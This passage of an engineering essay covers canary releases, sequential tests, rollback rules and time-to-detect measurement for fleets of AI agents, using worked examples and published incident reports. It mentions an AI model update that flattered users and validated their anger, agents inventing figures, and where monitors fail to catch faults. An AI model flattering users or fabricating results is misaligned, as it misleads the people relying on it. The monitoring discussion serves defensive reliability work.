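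The new version must also stay fixed during the test. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) recommends treating any further change as a new candidate, because the earlier results no longer apply to the version that is running. This holds for a small correction to the instructions as well as for a new model.

Caching can make a healthy canary look expensive. If invoices arrive evenly, the old version starts a run every 76 seconds, so its standing instructions stay in a cache that lasts five minutes. The canary starts a run only every 24 minutes, so its instructions are billed at the uncached price each time, an extra cost that would disappear after a full release. Leaving the first step of each run out of the cost comparison removes most of this bias, and cache failures later in the run would still show up.

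### Why to split by task type

A 5% canary across the invented fleet has 100 runs a day: 60 invoice matches, 30 code repairs and 10 research tasks. If the new version doubles the cost of invoice matching and changes nothing else, the average cost of the canary's runs rises by about 14 cents. That is only about a quarter of the average's standard error, which is about 51 cents because of chance differences, including how many expensive research tasks fall in the sample.

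The fault is obvious in the 60 invoice runs alone. Doubling the cost raises its logarithm by 0.69, and the standard error of the average log cost is 0.5/√60, or 0.065, so the shift is more than 10 standard errors after a single day. The fault didn't show in the fleet-wide figure because each research task costs over 40 times as much as an invoice match and its cost varies far more.

A new version can also improve one kind of work while damaging another. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) found that additions to an agent's prompt raised some measures and lowered others, with correct data formatting and the use of sources among the measures affected. An average across tasks could show no change. Anthropic had a related problem with Claude Code in spring 2026, when three changes each affected a different slice of traffic on a different schedule. Together they looked like a broad,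 inconsistent decline, which made the causes harder to find.

No published experiment appears to have compared separate agent canaries for each task type with one fleet-wide canary. The available literature is mostly advice and descriptions of practice. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (2026) describes giving new versions 1–5% of the work while monitoring escalations, errors and customer satisfaction. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026), a survey, cites a recommendation to release agents in stages. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) notes that canary methods have had little formal treatment even for ordinary machine-learning models whose data is shifting. The case for separate canaries therefore rests largely on calculations like the one above, which a team can repeat with its own records.

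### How many days a canary needs

Splitting the work leaves fewer runs in each comparison, so small faults take longer to find. The number of canary runs needed is approximately:

n = (2.49 × s / d)²

Here s is the log spread of the task type's costs and d is the rise to detect, as a logarithm. The 2.49 is the sum of two normal-distribution values, 1.64 for a 5% false-alarm rate in a test for rises only and 0.84 for an 80% chance of detecting the rise. The formula treats the baseline as known. For a 17% rise, d is about 0.16, so code repair needs (2.49 × 0.8/0.16)², or about 155 runs.

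| Task type | Canary runs a day at 5% | To find a 17% rise | To find a 38% rise | To find a doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice matching | 60 | 61 runs, 1 day | 16 runs, 6 hours | 4 runs, 2 hours |
| Code repair | 30 | 155 runs, 5 days | 39 runs, 31 hours | 9 runs, 7 hours |
| Open research | 10 | 242 runs, 24 days | 61 runs, 6 days | 13 runs, 31 hours |

Using the same waiting period for every task type makes little sense given these figures. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* suggests giving a changed prompt 5–10% of traffic and watching it for 24 to 48 hours. At 10% for 48 hours, the smallest cost increase that monitoring could reliably detect in the invented fleet would be about 8% for invoices, 20% for code repair and nearly 50% for open research.

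Other measures need their own calculations. Detecting a fall in the success rate from 80% to 70% takes about 110 runs, or 11 days if the new version gets 5% of research tasks. Google says a canary must last at least as long as one piece of work. If some research runs take two days, a one-day canary will miss them.

### Checking early without extra false alarms

Few teams will wait 24 days without looking at the results. But an ordinary test has a 5% false-alarm rate only if the team uses it once, at a sample size chosen in advance. Each extra look raises the probability of finding a significant difference by chance. With ten evenly spaced looks at an ordinary two-sided test, the false-alarm rate is about 19%.

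In *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing*, Netflix engineers Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian (2022) measured an extreme version of this problem. They simulated two identical versions and tested for a difference after every new pair of observations, up to 5,000 pairs. Two standard tests wrongly found a difference in 64 and 57 of 100 simulations, while a sequential test, which is designed for repeated checks, found no difference in any of them.

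A sequential test sets stricter limits so that its false-alarm rate applies to all the checks combined. Netflix's test draws a band around each version's observed distribution, wide enough to contain the true distribution throughout the test with a chosen probability. It rejects the new version as soon as the bands separate at any point, and accepts it once the largest plausible difference is smaller than a preset tolerance. Without the acceptance rule, a test of a healthy version would usually never end.

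Lindon and colleagues compare whole distributions because an average can miss rare, very long delays. In one canary, their test detected slower video starts after about 65 seconds. In another, it took 11 seconds to detect a bug that stopped playback on several devices. They say Netflix's existing method would have taken 30 minutes or more.

Detection would be slower for a fleet of agents, because Netflix has far more observations. With 155 runs, the confidence band extends about 22 percentage points each way if results are checked continuously, compared with 12 if they are checked once. A 17% rise in the cost of code repair changes the share of runs below any given cost by at most 8 points. The Netflix test would need roughly 1,900 canary runs to detect that change, which would take about two months if the canary received 5% of runs.

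A test aimed only at average log cost needs far fewer runs. The statistician Abraham Wald published a suitable one, the sequential probability ratio test, in the 1940s. For code repair, the monitor takes z, the number of standard deviations between a canary run's log cost and the control's average, and adds this amount to a running total:

0.2 × (z − 0.1)

The 0.2 is the 17% rise measured in standard deviations (0.16/0.8), and the 0.1 is half of that. The total is calculated like a CUSUM, but without the resets to zero. The test rejects the new version if the total reaches ln(0.80/0.05) = 2.77, and passes it if the total falls to ln(0.20/0.95) = −1.56. These limits give about the same error rates as the ordinary test with 155 runs.

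| True change in code-repair cost | Ordinary test | Sequential test, on average |
|---|---|---|
| None | 155 runs, 5 days | About 70 runs, 2.3 days |
| 17% rise | 155 runs, 5 days | About 100 runs, 3.3 days |
| Doubling | 155 runs, 5 days | About 19 runs, 15 hours |

An unlucky test can last longer than five days, so the team should set a deadline. The team should also keep charting the count of very expensive runs, as it does for CUSUM.

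Removing variation unrelated to the release also saves time. *Anytime-Valid Linear Models and Regression Adjusted Causal Inference in Randomized Experiments* (2022) adjusted Netflix canary data for other known variables and reached an answer sooner. In the invented fleet, adjusting for the programming language cuts the log spread of code repair from 0.8 to 0.7, so the ordinary test needs 118 runs instead of 155.

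### Choosing the shares and the order

The share of runs the canary needs to finish a test in a chosen number of days is n divided by the runs available in that time. To find a 17% rise in research costs within 10 days, the team needs 242 of 2,000 runs, or 12%. The formula for n applies when the baseline is known. If the team instead compares the canary with control runs from the same days, it should divide n by one minus the share, which adds only 5% to n at a 5% share but doubles it at 50%. Finding the 17% rise this way would therefore take almost five days even if research work were split equally between the versions.

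Giving the canary a smaller share of tasks exposes about the same number of them to a fault before the test reaches a result, because the test needs about n runs whatever the share. If 61 faulty invoice runs could do unacceptable damage, spreading them over a month doesn't make the test acceptable. The team should reduce what each run can do, for example by having a clerk approve every payment the canary proposes. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* similarly lists permissions and scope among the things a canary can limit, and suggests that splitting traffic may be enough for an agent that only reads and summarises.

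A sensible order starts with work that is easy to undo:

| Order | Task type | How to undo a mistake | Share | Extra restriction | Time to find a 17% rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Open research | Discard the report | 12% | None | 10 days |
| 2 | Code repair | Reject or reverse the change | 5% | A person approves each change | 5 days |
| 3 | Invoice matching | Recover the money, if possible | 2% | A clerk approves each payment | 2.5 days |

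The research stage can reveal faults common to all the agents, such as a broken tool or a loop in the harness. It can't show that the new version checks suppliers properly, so invoice matching still needs its own test.

Google strongly advises running one canary at a time, because overlapping canaries can affect each other's results. Run one after another, these three stages would take about two and a half weeks, which is too slow for a team that releases weekly. Such a team could use the canaries to look only for rises of 38% or more, which takes about four and a half days in total, and leave smaller rises to the ordinary detectors after full release. On all 600 daily code repairs, CUSUM detects a 17% rise in about 10 hours. A disastrous fault is much less likely during those hours because the new version has already been through the canaries.

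Before the first stage, a team can also copy real tasks to the new version and discard its answers. Google calls this teeing. No customer sees these answers, but the copied runs cost as much as real ones, and an agent with working tools could pay the same invoice twice. Teeing suits agents that only read data, or agents whose tools the team has replaced with harmless imitations.

### Rules for widening and rolling back

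The team should write its rules before the release, while nobody has a stake in a particular result. Davidovič and Beyer (2018), in *Canary Analysis Service*, describe a process that can roll forward, roll back or alert a person. For a fleet, the rules might be:

| Result | Action |
|---|---|
| The canary takes a forbidden action or exceeds an absolute limit on errors or spending | The dispatcher returns all work to the old version at once |
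| The sequential test rejects the new version on any chosen measure | The dispatcher does the same, and an engineer reads the runs |
| Every measure passes, the minimum time is over, and a person has read a sample of runs | The share rises to 25%, then to 100% |
| The deadline arrives without a clear result | The old version stays, and a named person decides what to do |

One improper deletion is enough to trigger the first rule, since waiting for statistical evidence would mean waiting for more deletions. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey, also suggests rolling back automatically when data leaks or the mix of tool calls is abnormal. The absolute limits matter because the two versions often share databases and other services. If the canary overloads a database, the old version slows down too, so the difference in speed between the two may stay small.

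Each extra measure adds another chance to reject a healthy version. With 12 independent measures, each tested at 5%, the chance of at least one false rejection is 46%. Testing each at about 0.4% brings that chance back down to 5% but requires nearly twice as many runs. Google suggests using no more than about a dozen measures, ranked by how well they reflect problems that users would notice. A fleet with few runs should probably use four or five, starting with cost, success rate, escalation rate and the mix of tools.

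A rollback sends new tasks to the old version, but it doesn't recall an email or recover a payment, and the old version can still read any notes the new one saved to shared memory. The record of the canary should therefore include every outside action it took. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* recommends recording both versions, the start and end times, the amount of work exposed, the measurements and alerts, the reason for any rollback, and the steps taken to repair its effects. It also says someone must have explicit authority to stop the canary.

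### Faults that got through

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes faults that reached customers even though the company deploys to small canary groups first, but it doesn't report what each canary showed. On 5 August 2025, a routing error began sending some Claude Sonnet 4 requests, initially 0.8%, to servers configured for much longer inputs. Users began complaining early that month, but Anthropic found the complaints hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback.

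On 29 August, a routine load-balancing change at Anthropic sent more requests to the wrong servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the error affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. Anthropic had opened an investigation by late August, about three weeks after the error began, and deployed a fix on 4 September.

A fault affecting 0.8% of runs is very hard to find in a canary. Suppose that 5% of runs normally fail and that every run with the fault also fails. A test with 80% power would need about 5,300 canary runs, which would take three months of invoice matching if the canary received 5% of the runs. If the fault affected 16% of runs, about 21 canary runs would be enough. So a version with this fault could have correctly passed the canary test under its rules, and a later change elsewhere could still have made the fault serious.

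Anthropic introduced two more faults on 25 and 26 August, which made the reports more confusing. One occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, and Anthropic rolled it back on 2 September. The other came from a compiler bug, and Anthropic rolled it back on 4 or 12 September, depending on the model. Anthropic's evaluations had missed the decline that users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The company has since added a test for unexpected characters and promised to run quality evaluations continuously on its live systems.

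In April 2025, a small number of users in an OpenAI trial liked a faulty update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update made the model flatter users and validate their doubts and anger. Other tests before release also looked good. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but no evaluation in the release process measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update on 24 and 25 April, recognised the problem by 27 April and began a full rollback on 28 April. The rollback took about 24 hours.

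More trial users might have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong decision, because the fault raised approval ratings. An invoice agent that approves everything could also pass a canary if the team measured only speed and supplier satisfaction. The rules above therefore require someone to read a sample of runs even when every measure passes.

Internal tests can miss a fault if they aren't varied enough. After several weeks of internal testing showed no decline, Anthropic added an instruction to Claude Code on 16 April 2026 that limited the length of its replies. A broader set of evaluations later found a 3% drop on one evaluation, and Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April. It has promised gradual rollouts and longer observation periods for changes that might make the model less capable.

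### What canaries miss

A canary that is too small or too short will probably miss a rare fault. If a fault spoils one run in 2,000, a canary of 100 runs a day will take 20 days on average to hit it once. Seeded tests with unusual inputs can catch some of these faults, but the team has to think of the inputs first.

A canary test can end before a slow fault becomes noticeable. If a memory file makes each day's code repairs 1% more expensive than the previous day's, the cost has risen by only about 5% when a five-day canary ends. In *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*, Tibo (2025) describes a related difficulty with OpenAI's coding agent. The team investigated complaints that the agent was getting worse and found no single large cause. It blamed several smaller problems and gradual shifts in behaviour, some of them encouraged by new features.

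To catch slow faults, the team can leave 5% of the work on the old version for a month or two after the release. In the memory example, a weekly comparison would show the difference clearly after about three weeks. This works only while the old model is still available and the two versions have separate memory.

Some faults appear only when several agents run the new version at once. If each agent has a 5% chance of running it, both agents in a two-agent conversation will be new only once in 400 conversations. A pair of new agents that keep asking each other for clarification could easily escape notice until the full release, when every pair is new. Assigning each workflow to a single version fixes this, because all the agents in 5% of workflows are then new. It still won't reproduce the load of a full release. Google notes that performance faults typically appear only under heavy load, so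 a database that handles 100 new agents may fail with 2,000.

A comparison between versions also can't reveal a fault that affects both. If a company's agents ran on Sonnet 4 in August 2025, requests from both its canary and its control could have been misrouted, with no difference between the two and no connection to the company's own release. Monitoring against each task type's ordinary baseline therefore has to continue during and after a canary.

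## Measuring time-to-detect

When a new release causes a fault, the team knows the earliest time the fault could have started. For most other faults, it has to work out the start afterwards. Even after a bad release, people can disagree about which events should start and stop the clock. That choice can change the measured time-to-detect severalfold, so a team should write down both events before it quotes a figure.

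### When the clock starts and stops

In the invoice example, the faulty version went live on Monday at 09:00 and approved its first doubtful invoice at 09:04, which the log recorded immediately. The detector fired on Tuesday at 15:00, and an engineer recognised the fault at 16:30. Suppose also that the first wrong payment left the bank on Tuesday at 10:00, and that a different engineer opened the alert at 15:20, mistook the fault for a month-end effect and closed the alert.

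| Clock starts | Alert fires | Someone reads it | Someone recognises the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version goes live | 30 h | 30 h 20 min | 31 h 30 min |
| First faulty action, and first record | 29 h 56 min | 30 h 16 min | 31 h 26 min |
| First harm | 5 h | 5 h 20 min | 6 h 30 min |

The longest figure is more than six times the shortest, for the same fault and the same monitor.

Published definitions of time-to-detect from site reliability engineering, the discipline of keeping large online services running, tend to measure from the start of harm. *Using Incident Metrics to Improve SRE at Scale*, an O'Reilly chapter by Martin Check of Microsoft's Azure cloud service, defines it as the time from the start of impact until an operator can see the incident. The clock starts when customers could first notice the impact, even if the monitoring missed it. The monitoring company Datadog uses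 a similar definition in its *Analytics and Reporting* documentation, measuring from the earliest customer impact to detection.

This works well for a website, where customers usually notice a failure at once. An agent's mistake may do no harm for days, and a good monitor can raise an alert before the harm occurs. If the detector had fired on Monday at 20:00, the time-to-detect measured from first harm would have been minus 14 hours. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI for robots, points out that the lead time between an alarm and a failure is meaningful only if both events are identified. It adds that an alarm isn't false merely because someone intervened and prevented the failure.

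For a fleet, time-to-detect is usually best measured from the first faulty action, the earliest event that a monitor of agents' behaviour could detect. A version may carry a bug for weeks before an unusual input triggers it, and measuring from the release would count those weeks as detection delay. If records reach the log six hours late, measuring from the first log record omits six hours in which the agents were already doing damage. The time from first harm is still worth recording as a second figure, since it shows how long the damage continued before anyone could know.

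Time-to-detect should end at the first alert or report that a responder could act on, so an alert sent to a disused mailbox doesn't count. A responder can still read an alert without understanding it. Taylor (2019), in *Shrinking the impact of production incidents using SRE principles*, describes an engineer who acknowledges a page at night and goes back to bed while the incident develops. Taylor suggests asking whether the alert made the gravity of the incident clear and whether the engineer was receiving more alerts than one person could handle. *The TTD Trap*, an engineer's blog post, mentions an incident review in which an alarm had been firing for 20 months without anyone thinking it significant, though the monitor would score very well if time-to-detect ended at the alert.

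The post proposes measuring time to react instead of time to detect, but a team can easily record both.

### Recording every timestamp

It is better to store the time of each event and calculate the gaps between events. A team that stores only the final time-to-detect can't recalculate it under another definition or find where the delay arose.

| Gap | What a long gap suggests |
|---|---|
| First faulty action to the record's arrival at the monitor | Slow logging |
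| Arrival to alert | An insensitive detector, or too few runs |
| Alert to someone reading it | Too few staff, or an alert sent to the wrong team |
| Reading to recognition | An unclear alert, or too many false ones |
| Recognition to containment | No quick way to stop the agents |

The incident record should also name who or what detected the fault first, such as a cost detector, a reviewer model, an employee or a customer. Check's team found that time-to-detect was ten times as long when customers discovered an outage as when monitoring did, so it started tracking the share of incidents that monitoring detected first. An engineering manager can act on that share more easily than on an instruction to detect faults faster, though monitoring can detect an incident first and still take a long time to do so.

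Software defaults can distort these records. When someone declares an incident from an alert, Datadog uses the alert's time as the detection time. If no alert is linked, it uses the time of declaration. So if a customer calls at 14:00 and someone declares an incident at 14:30 without linking an alert, the recorded detection time is 14:30. Responders can override the times manually, which changes the calculated figures but not the original timeline.

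An incident's onset often remains uncertain even after a careful investigation. John Allspaw, a researcher on software incidents, claims in conference slides published by USENIX (2024) that an incident has no objective start time. Surfing Complexity's *Fun with incident data and statistical process control* (2025) analysed 591 incidents that the internet company Cloudflare reported in 2025, but left out some reports because their times were unclear. In one, Cloudflare said it had "noted" unexpected behaviour between 23:00 and 15:45 the next day, which could mean either when the fault was present or when staff observed it.

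When a team doesn't know exactly when a fault began, it can record the onset as a range. Suppose an engineer finds a damaged memory file on Friday at 09:00, and backups show that the file was sound on Monday at 09:00 and damaged by Wednesday at 09:00. The fault went undetected for between 48 and 96 hours, and the incident record should give both numbers. For a fault that grows slowly, the team can also measure detection time from the point when the effect reaches a chosen size. If costs rise by 1% a day, nobody could reasonably expect an alert on day one, so the team might start the second measurement on day 10, when costs pass 10% above the fixed baseline.

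### Faults that nobody found

Averaging only the detected faults understates time-to-detect, because the faults the monitor missed have no detection time to include. Suppose a team deliberately introduces ten harmless faults and watches each for 24 hours. Its monitor finds seven of them, after 0.2, 0.5, 1, 1, 3, 6 and 9 hours. The mean of those seven is 20.7/7, or about 3.0 hours, which leaves out the three faults that went undetected for the full 24 hours.

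The other three are censored, meaning the team knows only that detection would have taken more than 24 hours. If the team counts each as 24 hours, the mean is (20.7 + 72)/10, or 9.3 hours. This is the average time a fault went undetected during its first day, and a lower bound on the true mean.

Now suppose that a better monitor finds the same seven faults at the same times, and an eighth after 20 hours.

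| Measure | First monitor | Better monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Faults found | 7 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Mean of the faults found | 3.0 h | 5.1 h |
| Mean with the rest counted at 24 h | 9.3 h | 8.9 h |
| Median of all ten | 4.5 h | 4.5 h |

The better monitor looks much worse if the team averages detection times over only the faults that were found. A team could also improve that average by switching off whichever detector finds the difficult faults. The median of all ten doesn't depend on what the team assumes about the undetected faults, as long as the monitor finds more than half. But it doesn't reflect the improvement here, because the eighth fault is in the slower half whether or not the monitor finds it.

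Published research sometimes averages the delay over detected failures only, as *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026), a study of monitors for robots, does. One of its comparison methods raised alarms late in three of four settings. In one of those settings, the average delay was 27% of the length of a trajectory, excluding the failures the method missed. The study also reports accuracy, which helps. Its failure onsets are estimates, because a language model, GPT-5.2, labelled them.

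A survival curve shows the share of faults still undetected at each time after onset, which avoids having to choose a single average. In the example, it starts at 100% and falls to 60% after one hour, 50% after three, 40% after six and 30% after nine, where it stays through hour 24. The area under the curve up to 24 hours is 9.3 hours, which equals the mean time-to-detect when each undetected fault is counted as 24 hours.

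The curve can also handle faults that the team watched for different lengths of time. The standard method, which Edward Kaplan and Paul Meier published in 1958, updates the share at each detection:

new share = old share × (1 − d/n)

Here d is the number of faults found at that moment, and n is the number that were undetected and still under observation just before it. Suppose the team had to remove one of the three undetected faults after four hours. Four faults are then under observation when the monitor finds one at hour six, so the share falls from 50% to 50% × 3/4, or 37.5%. Three are under observation when it finds another at hour nine, so the share falls to 37.5% × 2/3, or 25%. The method assumes that the reason for removing a fault is unrelated to how hard it was to detect.

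Most readers need only the share of anomalies found within a few fixed times. The first monitor finds 40% within an hour, 60% within eight hours and 70% within a day. The better one matches it at one and eight hours but finds 80% within a day. It makes sense to choose times that matter to the business, such as the time between an agent approving an invoice and the daily payment run.

Ten faults are too few to estimate the detection rate precisely. Finding seven of ten gives a 95% confidence interval of about 40% to 89% for the true rate. Finding 35 of 50 narrows the interval to about 56% to 81%.

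### Can an average show improvement?

Many organisations track their mean time to resolve incidents (MTTR) and expect it to fall when they buy a better tool. *Incident Metrics in SRE*, a 2021 report by Štěpán Davidovič of Google, tested that expectation using real incident durations from three companies. The data covered 798 incidents at company A, 350 at company B and 2,186 at company C, according to Courtney Nash's 2022 conference talk *The Scary Truth About Incident Metrics*.

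He drew two groups of incidents at random, shortened every incident in one group by 10%, and compared the two averages. He then repeated this many times. The improvement was real in every simulation, but the average often failed to show it. Arnott, in *What are MTTx Metrics Good For?*, quotes the results:

| Result | Company A | Company B | Company C |
|---|---|---|---|
| The average got worse | 38% of simulations | 40% | 20% |
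| The average improved by at least 15 minutes | 49% | 50% | 64% |

He also compared groups without shortening any incidents, and many of the simulations showed an average that had become much shorter or much longer.

The cause is the spread of incident durations. *Measuring Incident Duration*, a published analysis replying to Davidovič, fits company B's data with a log-normal distribution with a median of 70 minutes and a standard deviation of 1.25 in the natural log of duration. Under this fit, about 5% of incidents last less than nine minutes, and another 5% last more than nine hours. The average duration of 100 incidents has a standard error of about 19%, nearly twice the improvement it is supposed to reveal. The groups in Davidovič's simulations ranged from about 50 to 300 incidents.

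According to the reply, the ordinary mean is indeed misleading, but it is a mistake to stop measuring durations altogether. Its method compares average logarithms instead, which is equivalent to comparing geometric means. It uses simulations to estimate how many incidents a team needs to detect an improvement, counting a simulation as a success if the improvement is statistically significant.

| Real reduction in duration | Incidents in each group | Simulations that detected it |
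|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 8% |
| 10% | 1,000 | 47% |
| 10% | 2,000 | 76% |
| 10% | 4,000 | 96% |
| 25% | 100 | 36% |
| 50% | 100 | 97% |

At 100 incidents a year, an organisation would need 80 years of records to detect a 10% improvement reliably, but only two years to detect a halving. According to the reply, 80 organisations could collect the same data in one year by pooling their records.

The benefit of collecting more data depends on the shape of the distribution. Surfing Complexity's *MTTR* (2024) argues that incident durations follow a power law, in which extremely long incidents are far more common than in a log-normal distribution. Its simulation drew 25 incidents a month from a single power-law distribution with a true mean of 15 minutes. The first 12 months seemed to show a good start, a setback, a long improvement and then a sharp decline. With tails that heavy, even thousands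 of incidents may not give a stable average. However, *MTTR* offers no evidence that real durations follow a power law.

In a later talk, *Comparing Apples and Volkswagens*, Nash reports repeating the 10% experiment on public incident data. Only a company with thousands of incidents came close to a usable average, and even that average was sometimes wrong.

The argument continued on a podcast that Google (2026) recorded at a reliability conference. Two engineers complained that a keynote speaker had brought MTTR back, and one of them, Colette Alexander, added that a ten-minute incident can hurt a business more than a three-week one. In *Incident Management Metrics That Matter*, de Vesine and Luck (2025) accept that simple averages mislead when events are rare, but say that engineers have to offer managers an alternative, not just tell them to stop measuring.

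Davidovič studied whole incidents, and detection is only one part of each. Detection times are probably skewed in the same way, since many faults show up within minutes and a few last for weeks. If a fleet has 12 real incidents a year and its detection times have the same log spread of 1.25, comparing two years would reveal a halving of detection time only about one time in four. A fall in the yearly average is therefore poor evidence that a new monitor works. Collecting more incidents also doesn't account for the faults that nobody found.

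The shortage of data is easier to fix for detection than for whole incidents. As Nash says, a company can get more data for its MTTR only by having more incidents. But a team can introduce as many harmless faults as is practical, and test two monitors on the same ones. To have an 80% chance of showing that a new monitor is 25% faster, it needs about 295 faults per monitor if each monitor gets different faults. If both monitors get the same faults, and the difference between the natural logs of their detection times has a standard deviation of 0.5, it needs only about 24. The 0.5 is invented, but a paired comparison will nearly always need fewer faults, because some faults are hard for every monitor to detect.

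### Real incidents, seeded faults and replay

Real incidents are the only direct evidence of which faults happen and how much harm they do, but they are few and their onsets are uncertain. A more serious problem is that an incident log contains only the faults that someone eventually found. Undetected faults aren't recorded even as censored cases, so the log can't show what share of faults the monitoring finds. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) proposes shared databases of agent failures with standard fields for severity, cause and conditions, similar to the reporting system in aviation. These would ease the shortage of incidents but would still omit the faults that nobody found.

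A seeded fault is a harmless fault that the team introduces at a known time to test a monitor. The team also knows how many faults it introduced, so it can calculate the share the monitor found. The main doubt is whether seeded faults resemble real ones.

*Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) gives some reason for that doubt. Dubey injected faults into live agent runs at known steps and tested a monitor that learns from healthy runs and raises alarms with CUSUM. The detection rates below come from several sets of runs, with the threshold set to flag 5% of healthy validation runs.

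| Injected fault | Share detected |
|---|---|
| The agent repeats itself | 48–100% |
| Tool errors follow one another | 17–100% |
| The agent's goal changes suddenly | 66–86% in four sets out of five |
| A tool returns garbled data | 5–50% |
| A search returns the wrong document | 0–20% |

Dubey also collected 30 runs with no injected faults, 11 of which failed on their own. In seven of those the agent stopped without finishing, and in three it made up a figure. The monitors caught only one of the three made-up figures, and they ranked the failed runs no higher than the healthy ones. Even with a baseline from runs at the same randomness setting, they flagged 36% of healthy runs. Eleven failures are too few to estimate a detection rate, but most were of kinds the injected faults hadn't covered. A five-line check for unfinished answers caught all seven runs that stopped early.

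Detection also depends on how much of the run is left after the fault begins. In an external collection of 771 failed runs, 61% ended within three steps of the fault, and the monitor detected fewer than 5% of all the failures. It detected about half of those with at least nine steps remaining. A team that always seeds faults at the start of long runs will therefore overestimate how well its monitor works.

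Replay means running a monitor over the stored records of a past incident to see when it would have raised an alert. It takes little effort, uses a real fault, and can be repeated for every proposed change to the monitor. But the team already knows what went wrong, so it can easily choose the measure and threshold that would have caught it. Dubey's study gives a small example of this hindsight effect. A set of checks written after inspecting failed runs caught 60% of the failures in those runs, and the same checks caught 54% of the failures in 120 new runs.

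To make replay more reliable, the team should fix the monitor's settings before opening the incident's records and build the baseline only from data that existed before the onset. It should feed in each record at the time the monitor would have received it, including any delay in the logs. It should also run the same monitor over several healthy months to count its false alarms. Even a careful replay shows only when an alert would have fired, not whether anyone would have read it or how the agents would have behaved if someone had stepped in.

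The three sources work best together. A team can use real incidents to choose which faults to seed, seeded faults to measure the share detected, and replay to test a change quickly before running a new round of seeding.

### A programme of seeded faults

1. **Choose the kinds of fault.** The team's own incidents should come first on the list. Research on fault injection can fill the gaps. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) includes repeated tool calls, tasks sent to the wrong agent, slow or missing replies between agents, and oversized responses that fill the model's memory. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) adds stale information and contradictory evidence, and separately tests answers that look plausible but are wrong.
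2. **Make each fault harmless.** A test invoice can name a supplier whose account the team owns, and a decoy key can open an empty folder. To test for forbidden actions, the harness can issue the forbidden call itself in the agent's name. Every seeded run also needs a hard limit, and one named person who can stop it.
3. **Inject the fault between the agent and its tools.** *When Agentic Executions Fail* places small programs at the points where an agent calls a tool, a model or another agent, so the agent's own code stays the same. A setting determines which call to alter and how.
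4. **Record the onset automatically, and hide the record from the monitor.** The tool in *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) marks the affected step in the trace as faulted, which gives an exact onset. The monitor must read a copy without the mark, or it may simply learn to detect the mark.
5. **Check that the fault took effect.** *SSCBench* (2026), a study of whether fault tests of agents are valid evidence, injects a fault only if the agent can solve the same task without it. It reports separately the runs in which the agent never used the altered information. If an agent never opens the corrupted file, the monitor hasn't missed anything.
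6. **Vary the timing.** The faults should begin at random times, including nights and weekends, and at different points within a run. The people who respond to alerts shouldn't know the schedule.
7. **Watch every fault for the same period.** A fault still undetected at the end is a censored case. The team then removes it, tells the responders and keeps the affected runs out of the baselines.

Some faults show only in averages, so seeding them in live work would spoil hundreds of runs. A team can instead alter a copy of the records, for example by raising every recorded cost of code repair by 17%. Running the detector on this copy tests whether its real delay matches the ten hours that its average run length predicts. It doesn't test the logging, which happens before the records are altered.

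Ten faults of each kind for each task type is a reasonable start. With five kinds and three task types, that makes 150 in total, or about 12 a week for a quarter. The results for the invented fleet might look like this, as the number found within 24 hours out of ten:

| Fault | Invoice matching | Code repair | Open research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated tool call | 10 | 10 | 9 |
| Expired login | 10 | 9 | 6 |
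| Skipped check | 9 | 6 | 2 |
| Plausible wrong figure | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Use of a decoy key | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Ten faults are too few to distinguish a detection rate of 70% from one of 80%, but enough to show that the monitor misses most faults of a given type. If it finds none of the ten, the team can be 95% confident that it finds fewer than about 26% of such faults. The results in this table show that the monitor can't be relied on to catch wrong figures. A check that recalculates the total would help more than a more sensitive detector.

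The monitor found 103 of the 150 seeded faults, or 69%, but that share depends on which faults the team chose to seed. If the team seeded another 30 repeated tool calls and the monitor caught them at the same rate as the earlier ones, the share would rise to 73% with no change to the monitor. An overall figure should weight each kind of fault by the team's best estimate of how often it occurs in real incidents.

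Results are also more useful when reported separately for each kind of fault, because monitors differ in what they miss. Dubey's reviewer model caught 55% of faults when measured, compared with the 90% Dubey had first assumed. It found every sudden change of goal but only 18% of cases where a tool returned corrupted content. Dubey also found that a monitor calibrated on one model did no better than chance on another, where it flagged 75% of healthy runs. The team should therefore seed a smaller round of faults again after any change of model.

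### The false-alarm rate beside every figure

A monitor that raises an alert every minute will detect every fault within a minute, so time-to-detect is meaningful only if the team also reports the false-alarm rate for the same period and settings. *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) reports a monitor that, with a strict threshold, raised no false alarms on coding runs but caught only 11.3% of failures. With a looser threshold, it caught 85.2% of failures, and 86.4% of its alerts were correct. For a similar setting, the study reports a "lift" of 1.02. If lift compares precision with the share of runs that failed, flagging every run would have been almost as precise.

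False alarms can also be mistaken for detections. At the looser CUSUM threshold of 5, the invented organisation with 300 streams has nearly eight false alarms a day. If any alert within 24 hours of a seeded fault counts as finding it, a monitor that detects no faults will still appear to find almost all of them. Counting only alerts about the affected task type reduces the problem, but with five measures for each type, a false alarm still occurs in about 12% of 24-hour periods. The team can measure this rate by picking random periods with no seeded fault and counting how often an alert would have passed as a detection. An alert should count only if it would lead a responder to the fault.

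Reporting the false-alarm rate alongside time-to-detect also protects the team from the side effects of a time-to-detect target. *The TTD Trap* warns that when managers reward a low time-to-detect, engineers add alerts until nobody reads them. Raising the CUSUM threshold from 5 to 9 would look like a failure on a dashboard that shows only time-to-detect, even though it removes about 98% of the false alarms.

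## How long detection took in the July 2026 OpenAI incident

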